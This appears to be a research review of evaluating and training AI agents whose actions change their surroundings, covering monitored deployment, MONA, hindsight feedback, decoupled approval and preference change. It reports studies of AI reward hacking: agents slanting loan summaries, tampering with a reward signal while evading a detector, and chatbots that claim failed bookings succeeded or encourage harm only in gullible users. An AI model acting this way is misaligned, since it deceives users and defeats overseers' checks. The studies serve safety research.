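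A replay can't show the effect of a forecast that people act on. GPT-5.5's forecasts were sometimes ahead of the prices on Polymarket, a betting site, including on the winner of the Super Bowl. Goel and colleagues suggest that betting on such forecasts could earn large profits. But big enough bets would have moved the prices, and other traders might have copied them, so the recorded prices are an unreliable guide to what the agent would have earned.

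A simulated market can respond to an agent's trades. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built trading tasks in two versions. In one, the agent's trades don't affect prices. In the other, the agent trades with five opponents, and later prices move when buying and selling are out of balance. This comes close to directly comparing fixed tests with responsive ones, although the opponents' strategies never change.

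Their main results compare nine ways for an agent to use its past experience, such as keeping memories or written skills, rather than the two kinds of market. They still give a reason to be careful with tests on familiar conditions. The two methods that did best on new episodes resembling the training ones kept their places when the opponents or the presentation of the market changed, but the third dropped to eighth and did worse than an agent that had learned nothing.

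Unlike replays, simulations depend on people or models to invent the rules for how the world responds. Goel and colleagues consider these rules imperfect stand-ins for the way society changes. They regard live deployment as the most realistic option, but it is slow, expensive and potentially unsafe, and nobody can repeat it exactly with another agent.

### A stricter reviewer hides an improvement

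Monitored deployment also depends on who does the monitoring. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. Reviewer A worked throughout, and Reviewer B joined on 21 May. B scored recordings from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than A did.

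In Zhang and Esposito's model, the average score in batch $t$ is

$$\bar{y}_t = \theta_t + \sum_r s_{rt}\gamma_r + \text{noise},$$

where $\theta_t$ is the agent's reliability, $s_{rt}$ is the share of the batch that reviewer $r$ scored, and $\gamma_r$ is how generous or strict that reviewer is. On 10 August reviewer B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the average by $0.43 \times 0.79 \approx 0.34$. Since 9 May, the agent had improved by 0.48 on reviewer A's scale, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13.

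Over the whole period, the raw scores rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month. Adjusting for the reviewers raised that estimate to 0.102, and Reviewer A's scores alone gave 0.124. A manager looking only at the raw average would have concluded that five months of engineering had made no difference.

B was far stricter than A about delays in the conversation but nearly agreed with A about its structure, so adding a constant to all of B's scores wouldn't solve the problem. B was also less likely to report a critical failure, which made the agent look better on that measure. The adjustment was possible only because the two reviewers scored recordings from the same batches. Zhang and Esposito recommend that firms give part of every batch to two reviewers and keep at least one reviewer across all batches. They would treat a new version of a language-model judge as a new reviewer.

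Even the adjusted score could mislead, because if both reviewers had become more lenient together, it would look the same as a better agent. The candidates also changed. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and fewer applicants came through referrals later in the summer. Support tickets provide some independent evidence of improvement, since tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical problems.

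The agent's reliability also shifted between the firm's recorded updates. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about a score is as large as the effect of the biggest update they observed. They call this estimate imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes. If it is roughly right, a firm that evaluates its agent every three months is often relying on an outdated score.

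Nothing suggests that the interviewing agent caused the change of reviewers. In a feedback loop, an agent could cause such a change, for example if complaints about it led the firm to hire stricter reviewers. The agent's conduct would then affect both its real quality and the standard people used to measure that quality.

### Running the same agents both ways

The direct way to settle the disagreement is to run the same agents on frozen and responsive versions of the same tasks. In customer support, for example, ten agents could each serve 100 simulated customers for a month. In the frozen version, the same customers write in every day no matter how the agent treats them. In the responsive version, customers can lose patience, change what they ask for, or leave.

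A third version would help explain any difference. Each agent would serve the sequence of customers that resulted from another agent's conduct, so the mix of customers would change as it does in the responsive version, but the agent being tested would have no influence over it. If the ranking changed only in the responsive version, the cause would be the agents' own influence, not just a different set of customers.

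Researchers would have to run each version several times, since rankings also change by chance. If the rankings from two frozen runs differed at least as much as those from a frozen run and a responsive run, there would be no evidence that the frozen test gave a misleading ranking.

Developers would need to compare harms separately from scores. Suppose agent A satisfies 80% of customers in the frozen version and agent B satisfies 75%. In the responsive version, A still scores higher, satisfying 85% of the customers who remain while B satisfies 76%. But if each agent started with 100 customers and A drove away 25 while B drove away two, A has about 64 satisfied customers left and B has about 74. A developer who checked only whether the frozen test predicted the order of the scores would choose A, even though it satisfied fewer people.

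The experiment should include both agents trained on feedback from the responsive version and agents that have never encountered it, because an agent that has had no chance to benefit from losing customers may behave well in both versions. If the frozen test predicted the behaviour of the agents new to the responsive version but not of those trained in the loop, developers could still use it to screen new agents, but not to check an agent that has been learning from its own users.

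A company could check how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones by releasing two of the ten agents to small, separate groups of users and seeing whether complaints and departures differ as the simulation predicted.

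## Should the overseer see what the action led to?

A live trial records what happened after each action, including which customers complained or left. Researchers disagree about whether an overseer should see this record before scoring the action in training. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA so that the overseer judges an action by its expected results, which prevents the agent from earning reward through a result it has distorted. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters should see the consequences first, because otherwise an agent can earn reward with advice that only sounds good.

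### When a frozen model finishes the task

Farquhar and colleagues used their simulated loan applications to test what happens when approval depends on results. The agent first summarises an application, and a monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepts or rejects the application after reading only its own summary. It gets 1 if the decision matches the answer in the data and −1 if it doesn't. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality, as the researchers intended, can therefore average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

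In the original experiment, the approval for a summary came from a language model that read only the summary, and the MONA agent didn't use nationality. In the new version, which the researchers call grounded approval, a separate model with frozen weights read the summary and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries according to nationality, and the frozen model's decisions followed the slant. Multi-step reward hacking returned even though the agent still optimised one step at a time.

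Freezing the second model prevented it from learning a private code with the agent, but the agent didn't need one. The frozen model already reacted to the way a summary presented the facts. The causal path therefore still ran from the agent's action to its reward:

summary → frozen model's decision → approval

If slanted summaries led the frozen model to the recorded answer 80% of the time, the approval would average 0.6 instead of 0.4. Like the frozen model, demand in the promotion example followed a fixed rule, and an agent could still gain by steering demand.

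A separate test supports this explanation. Farquhar and colleagues took summaries written during ordinary training and gave them to a frozen model. Early in training, the frozen model's decisions scored almost as well as the agent's own, so the agent was mostly exploiting how such models already read summaries. The agent's decisions later scored higher than the frozen model's, presumably because the agent had learned to decode its own hints.

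The hack earned reward only because the recorded answers favoured one nationality. With fair answers, the frozen model's decision would have been a reasonable forecast of whether a summary was useful. Grounded approval is dangerous when the measure of the outcome is faulty, and a developer may not know about the fault.

### Degrees of dependence on the result

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

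1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer took over and finished the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the prediction.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
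6. The agent finishes the task for real, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect that in many cases the overseer should judge an action by predicting how useful it will be, since people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't carry out.

Even a pure prediction can reintroduce the hack if it predicts the wrong thing, such as the score. Traders in a market on the loan task might notice that a summary is slanted and correctly bet that it will score high. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders bet on it. Heath treats the range between the two ends of the list as an open problem, because MONA's protection may weaken as approval depends more on results.

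### When the rater hears only the sales pitch

Liang and colleagues object to the usual practice of asking people to rate an assistant as soon as a conversation ends. A customer who has just talked to a shopping assistant can't yet know whether the product is any good. The rating reflects what the customer expects, so the assistant can raise it by lying about the product.

In this method, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model simulates the consequences, such as the customer discovering that a new television lacks a promised feature. The rater sees these consequences before choosing between two assistants. The simulator can run without seeing the conversation, so that what the assistant says can't directly sway its predictions, but the assistant can still influence what the customer buys.

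In the main task, a customer with one essential requirement could buy one of three products. The assistant could see eight features of each product, but the customer had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored usefulness as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product failed the requirement, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438, buying it would score 1, and buying another suitable one for $1,860 would score 0.77.

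Llama 3.1 70B simulated both the customers and the raters in training. With immediate ratings, an assistant built on Llama 2 7B reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its usefulness was −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and usefulness was 0.18. Usefulness was still 0.12 when the much smaller assistant model simulated the consequences, which suggests that the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate.

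The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of two assistants built on Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy a product, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
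| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings hardly differ, so they would have given a developer no reason to prefer the more honest assistant. The purchases were imaginary, but the raters were people. Liang and colleagues also compared their model raters with people in ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority of 30 participants in all ten. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten.

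The experiment provides less evidence about the kind of overseer that MONA requires. The customers couldn't see the list of features, but an overseer with the list could have caught the lies before anyone bought anything.

Hindsight also leaves out whatever the customer never discovers. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so they would not learn from the result that they had overpaid by $180. In a simulation, researchers can show raters the facts about every option, but real customers seldom see them.

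Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattery, the problem Liang and colleagues address, is a single-step hack, and that hindsight feedback allows multi-step hacks again. They would rather keep foresight and find other ways to make overseers harder to fool. The two experiments are compatible because the shopping assistant couldn't change the facts about a product after the sale, while the loan agent was scored against faulty answers.

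*Future-as-Label* (2026) makes a similar case for hindsight in training models to forecast events. A model judge that rereads the forecaster's information may pass on its own biases, but the event provides new evidence. Hindsight works best when the forecast doesn't affect the event. If it does, a forecaster could improve its score by making the outcome more certain, as in the earlier example of the biased coin.

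### Asking about an action the agent may not take

A third arrangement separates the action the overseer judges from the action the agent takes. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed it several years before MONA. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, called the query. Training uses the overseer's answer only to adjust the probability of the query.

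Suppose an agent can work, which deserves an approval score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score comes next. If the overseer scores the action taken, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10. Suppose instead that the overseer scores a query, a second action drawn separately from the one taken, and that the agent draws each action half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the score of every query, so working averages 6 and tampering averages 5. Training favours working by a margin of 1, the same as it would without tampering.

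In general, let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval for query $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the distortion that the action taken adds. Because $k$ and $c$ are independent, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\right].$$

The distortion cancels only if it is the same for every query. An action that improves the overseer's opinion of that same action breaks this assumption. If tampering added 10 only to queries about tampering, those queries would average 5, and queries about working would stay at 1. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect the method might still work if such actions were rare enough.

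The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The score is stored as the distance between two movable blocks, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. In the table, the results for ordinary training come from a different family of training algorithms than the rest.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
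| Ordinary training, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training, with a score the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval alone removed most of the tampering, because the agents optimised one step at a time and had no reason to seek out the blocks. They still tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple. Separate queries reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks without triggering the detector.

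The overseer in these tests was a network trained on the true rewards, so its forecasts were unusually good. A human overseer would have to imagine the effects of actions the agent never took, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge may be harder than judging actions it took. Their results also come from only two training runs per method in most cases.

### What each arrangement leaves exposed

| Arrangement | Who forecasts the consequences | What the agent can still gain by influencing | Which error remains |
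|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement before the result | The overseer | The overseer's opinion of the action | Approval of bad plans that look good, and rejection of good plans that look bad |
| Judgement after the result | Nobody, or a simulator | The result, or the part of it that the rater sees | Credit for distorted results, and for harms that stay hidden |
| Approval of a separate query | The overseer, for an action the agent may not take | Opinions about particular kinds of action | The same forecasting mistakes, plus distortions that favour some queries |

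A separate query doesn't help if the overseer can't recognise a lie. For example, if the query is a false claim about a television and the overseer believes it, training reinforces the claim even if the agent never made it.

A commenter on the post *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* argues that a person's approval of one step is probably harder to hack than their approval of the result of a weeks-long task. This is a fair point against hindsight when the result is a long report or a large program, which may be as hard to judge as the plan was. It is weaker when the result is a plain fact, such as whether a television has the feature the customer asked for.

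### Move 37

Judging an action before seeing its results does the most harm when a good action looks like a mistake, as AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move against Lee Sedol did. An overseer who judged that move after the game would have given it credit for the win.

The example favours hindsight partly because Go has an exact definition of winning. Elsewhere, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a discovery, or it may have led to a situation where the score no longer measures what it should. People may not be able to tell which. Suppose a real discovery gains 1 point and a disguised failure loses 9. Accepting such strategies then produces a net gain on average only if more than 90% of them are real discoveries. In Go, the share is effectively 100%, but nobody knows the share for an agent that manages a company's accounts.

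A stronger forecaster could recover some of what is lost. Another Go program might have approved move 37, but the overseer would then have to trust that program's judgement. Overseers could also study past results, without changing the scores of the actions that produced them, to improve their forecasts and better recognise good ideas that once looked strange. But if the agent had distorted those results, the overseers would learn to approve the wrong actions, and the agent would again gain from its influence, only later.

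### One task with both traps

A direct comparison needs a task in which the agent can both fool the overseer with a good-looking plan and corrupt the result. The shopping assistant would suit this if it also handled returns. It could lie to sell a product, then make returns so tedious that unhappy customers gave up, making a bad purchase look like a success. To test separate queries, researchers could also let it send reviewers messages that made them more generous with every score.

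They would train one group of agents under each of the three arrangements and another with ordinary reinforcement learning, then score every agent by whether customers got a suitable product at the lowest price, using a product list not used in training or selection. Some products should be good choices that reviewers tend to dislike at first, so the experiment also measures how much is lost by rejecting unfamiliar ideas.

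Whether the overseer should see the outcome probably depends on how often each kind of judgement fails. If a reviewer believed 30% of lies before the sale, and a tedious returns process hid 50% of bad purchases afterwards, judging in advance would reward fewer lies. If the reviewer believed 60%, judging afterwards would reward fewer. Researchers should therefore vary how much reviewers know about the products and how easily customers give up on a return, to find when each kind of judgement works better.

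## Which changes to people's preferences may count as success?

When an agent changes what a person likes, there is no independent way to check whether the result is a success. By contrast, a product list can show that a customer bought the wrong television, whatever the customer thinks of it. The person might have called the result a failure before the change and call it a success afterwards, and a developer who scores the agent by either answer has already decided which set of preferences counts.

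Suppose an agent chooses a person's evening entertainment for two weeks. The person values a week of reading at 5 and a week of short clips at 2. After one week of clips, the person values reading at 1 and clips at 9.

| Two weeks of | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences held at the time | Scored by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
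| Clips | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

Reading scores 10 by all three standards because it leaves the person's preferences as they were. Clips score lower than reading by the first standard, slightly higher by the second and much higher by the third. More accurate measurement wouldn't settle which is better, since all six scores are already correct. Aiming for the performative optimum wouldn't settle it either, because each standard has its own optimum.

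### A decision process with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It consists of

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}\rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the world and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The symbol $\theta$ now describes the person, not a model. It stands for a cognitive state, which includes anything that affects the person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could reach, and each has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The transition rule

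$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

lets an action change the person as well as the world. In the example, $\Theta$ has two members, a reader and a clip-watcher, and a week of clips turns the first into the second.

The preferences a person has in any cognitive state can be used to score any action, including one the agent takes when the person is in a different state. For instance, the reader has a view about what the clip-watcher should see. A simpler model would treat $\theta$ as part of the world and use a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a model is naturally read as scoring each moment by the preferences held then, so using it this way means adopting the second standard in the table without defending it.

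A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reachable reward function. The developer then has to choose a utility function $U(\xi)$ that scores a whole history $\xi$ of states, actions and cognitive states. This choice turns the problem into an ordinary one with a fixed reward, but the mathematics doesn't determine which $U$ to choose.

Influence also needs a definition, and Carroll and colleagues measure it against an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the agent does nothing. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

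$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. This covers accidental changes as well as those the agent gains from, so it is broader than the control incentives in the theorem about MONA. It is also hard to apply to a news feed, which has to show people something.

Two of their cases have the same mathematical structure, but many people would object to the agent's influence in the first and approve of it in the second. In the first, an agent can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at 100. In the second, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. She rates the first nudge at −100, but it energises her, and she then rates each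 further nudge at 100. In their original states, Bob and Diana both rate the agent doing nothing at 10 per step. A general rule based only on these ratings must treat the two cases alike.

### Eight notions of success

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define success. The table applies them to the two-week example, assuming that without the agent, the person would have kept reading and enjoying it.

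| Notion | How it scores a policy | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences held at each moment | Clips | Rewards changing people into those who are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the preferences held at the end | Clips | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | By the preferences held at the start | Reading | Locks in early preferences, even at great cost to the later person |
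| Natural-shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the agent | Reading | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that course, and can still favour unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the preferences held at each moment, but only if they develop as they would have without the agent | Reading | Often leaves the agent nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step ahead | Reading | Misses delayed harm and limits what the agent can do |
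| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Accepts a policy only if no reachable cognitive state rates it below inaction | Reading | Often leaves the agent nothing useful to do |

Optimizing real-time reward becomes riskier as the agent plans further ahead. Over one week, reading scores 5 and clips score 2. Over two weeks, clips lead 11 to 10, and over ten weeks they lead 83 to 50. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible cognitive states who can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon. They think recommenders trained on long-term engagement come closest to optimizing real-time reward.

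Final reward resembles the common practice of training language models on people's judgements of finished answers. It also shows a limit of the hindsight feedback that worked for television purchases. A person looking back on two weeks of clips judges them with the preferences the clips produced.

The more cautious notions can also count bad influence as success. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An agent that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though the poet he has become rates every step at −10. An agent following the natural-shifts or myopic notion does the same. A myopic recommender will also show clickbait that people enjoy now, even if it makes them distrust the service later, whereas one with a longer horizon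 would take that distrust into account.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It requires

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged from cognitive state $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other passing policy improves on for some cognitive states without making it worse for others. In the example, the reader rates two weeks of clips at 4 and two weeks of reading at 10, so clips fail. The agent could still recommend a better book, worth 6 to the reader, if the clip-watcher rated it no lower than other books. But the rule also stops the personal trainer, because tired Diana objects. The constrained notion forbids nudging her as well.

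These small examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the developer knows every reward function and how the agent's actions change it. Real developers know much less, which makes the choice harder. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of how to do it.

### Learning whom to manipulate

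In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a chatbot on its users' ratings. They repeatedly retrained Llama 3 8B, a small model that was already safety-trained, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users across four kinds of task.

| Task | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
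|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encouragement | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
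| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The third task is closest to the two-week example, because the chatbot's advice changes the user's experience and so the ratings of its later replies. The researchers made the harmful choices pleasant, which they admit is unrealistic. In the therapy and political tasks, the chatbot mostly exploited users' existing tastes, so those results are better evidence that training on ratings exploits an evaluator's weaknesses than that it changes the evaluator's preferences.

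In the therapy task, Williams and colleagues also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and give harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible. Such behaviour is easy to miss, because a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

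Safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

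Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no problems in the trained chatbots. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the results were the same as the original model's. Language models given the chatbot's conversations with its training users could detect open encouragement of harm but sometimes missed subtler steering. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

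Language models simulated all the users. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real people would be expensive and might be unethical.

### What is known about real users

The best-known case of training on real users' ratings is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the update flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company said in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened its main reward signal. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI released it because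 users in a trial had rated it well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

A second deployment had a different side effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chatbot to get more "Love Reactions", which users can attach to messages, and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each. Users left more of these reactions when training gave them more weight, but the version trained with the most weight on them also began to end conversations unnecessarily. In both deployments, ratings from real people rewarded behaviour the developers didn't want. Neither deployment measured whether users' preferences changed.

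The strongest evidence that a chatbot can change preferences comes from randomised trials with 3,534 people in Britain, reported by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make the chatbot friendly and personal for some people and cold and formal for others.

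At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Yet after four weeks, the desire for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher among people who had used the friendly versions than among those who had used the formal ones. A single conversation had no measurable effect on that desire a month later. The friendly versions brought no detectable improvement in emotional or social health.

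People thus came to want more of something they were enjoying less. The two-week example uses one number for both wanting and liking, so the clip-watcher's 9 might measure pleasure or a habit that is hard to drop. If it measures a habit, even someone who thinks later preferences should count has a reason to reject it. However, the trial didn't train the chatbot on participants' ratings, so it shows that an agent can change people but not that training would lead it to do so.

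*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. One category was users handing their moral judgements over to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Some users who had sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

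These ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also found that risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. They can't tell whether the models, the users or users' willingness to give ratings changed.

None of these studies follows the whole loop in real people. A study that did so would need an agent that repeatedly learns from one group's ratings, a second group with an agent that never changes, and measurements of both groups' preferences before, during and some months after the trial. Researchers could do this ethically with something harmless, such as taste in music.

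### Influence that people want

A rule against changing preferences would forbid many kinds of influence that people value. Some patients see therapists to change what they want, and a good argument about animal suffering may change what someone is happy to eat. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives other examples, including schools that teach fairness and public health campaigns against smoking, and argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction. People often come to like an option more because they chose it, and the wording of a question can change their answer. An agent therefore can't avoid all influence on preferences, and a developer can't measure them without some risk of changing them.

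Supporters of a stricter rule can reply that an agent trained on ratings differs from an ordinary teacher. Pupils have several teachers, parents who can complain and exams that someone else sets. An agent trained on its users' approval is more like a teacher whose pay depends only on how grateful the pupils feel. Such a teacher would deserve more suspicion, and the agent may have millions of users.

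Preserving initial preferences is the strictest standard, and it protects the reader and Bob. But it would also lead a therapy chatbot to support a patient's unhealthy habits of thought if the patient approved of them at the start. The standard also depends on when the preferences are measured. A company that measured them again after the first week of clips would protect the taste for clips.

Requiring consent works better in the personal trainer example. If Diana asks on Sunday for nudges during the week, the trainer is allowed to nudge her on Tuesday even if she is reluctant. But it's unclear what the trainer should do if she withdraws the request. In a similar example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future orders for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that request and order some. People may also be unable to foresee what having a new preference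 will be like, and young children can't give informed consent to most of their education.

Under reflective endorsement, a change counts as success if the person approves of it after thinking about it. Therapy can meet this test even if the patient didn't know beforehand what it would achieve, but someone whom an agent has turned into a conspiracy theorist may also sincerely endorse the change. Approval counts for more if the person knows how the agent influenced them, has accurate information and has spent some time away from the agent. Even then, regret is stronger evidence against a change than approval is for it, because successful manipulation can remove the regret.

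Sharma and colleagues would add that the judgement must reflect the person's deeper values, which each person has to discover for themselves. This requirement is hard to apply if conversations help create those values, as Kanwal and Tran argue. Their distinction between layers of preference offers a partial answer. Someone who values health can reasonably ask an agent to weaken a craving, because the request comes from a more lasting commitment. The agent would need a much better justification to weaken that commitment to suit the craving.

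A developer might try to build such judgements into the reward by letting people rate the change itself. If the reader rated becoming a clip-watcher at −2, the real-time score for two weeks of clips would fall from 11 to 9, below the score for reading. Over three weeks, though, clips would score 18 and reading 15. The reader could set a larger penalty for a longer period, but the clip-watcher could then rate clips higher. Carroll and colleagues make this objection about Bob, whose two selves could keep raising their ratings to outvote each other. Only a veto would stop this, and a veto would bring back the caution of ParetoUD.

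The most workable approach is probably to require that people consent before anyone deliberately influences their preferences, and that they endorse the change some time later. Where nobody has asked for a change, their initial preferences would be the standard. This would permit the trainer and the therapist if people had sought their help, and it would rule out the clips and the conspiracy theories. It needs an exception for open argument, because people often benefit from a challenge they didn't ask for. The exception seems reasonable if the argument is honest and the person can easily answer it or leave.

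Developers should keep this standard out of the agent's reward. Rewarding the agent when people say they are glad to have changed would train it to change people so that they say this. In the two-week example, a person asked after the second week would approve of the clips.
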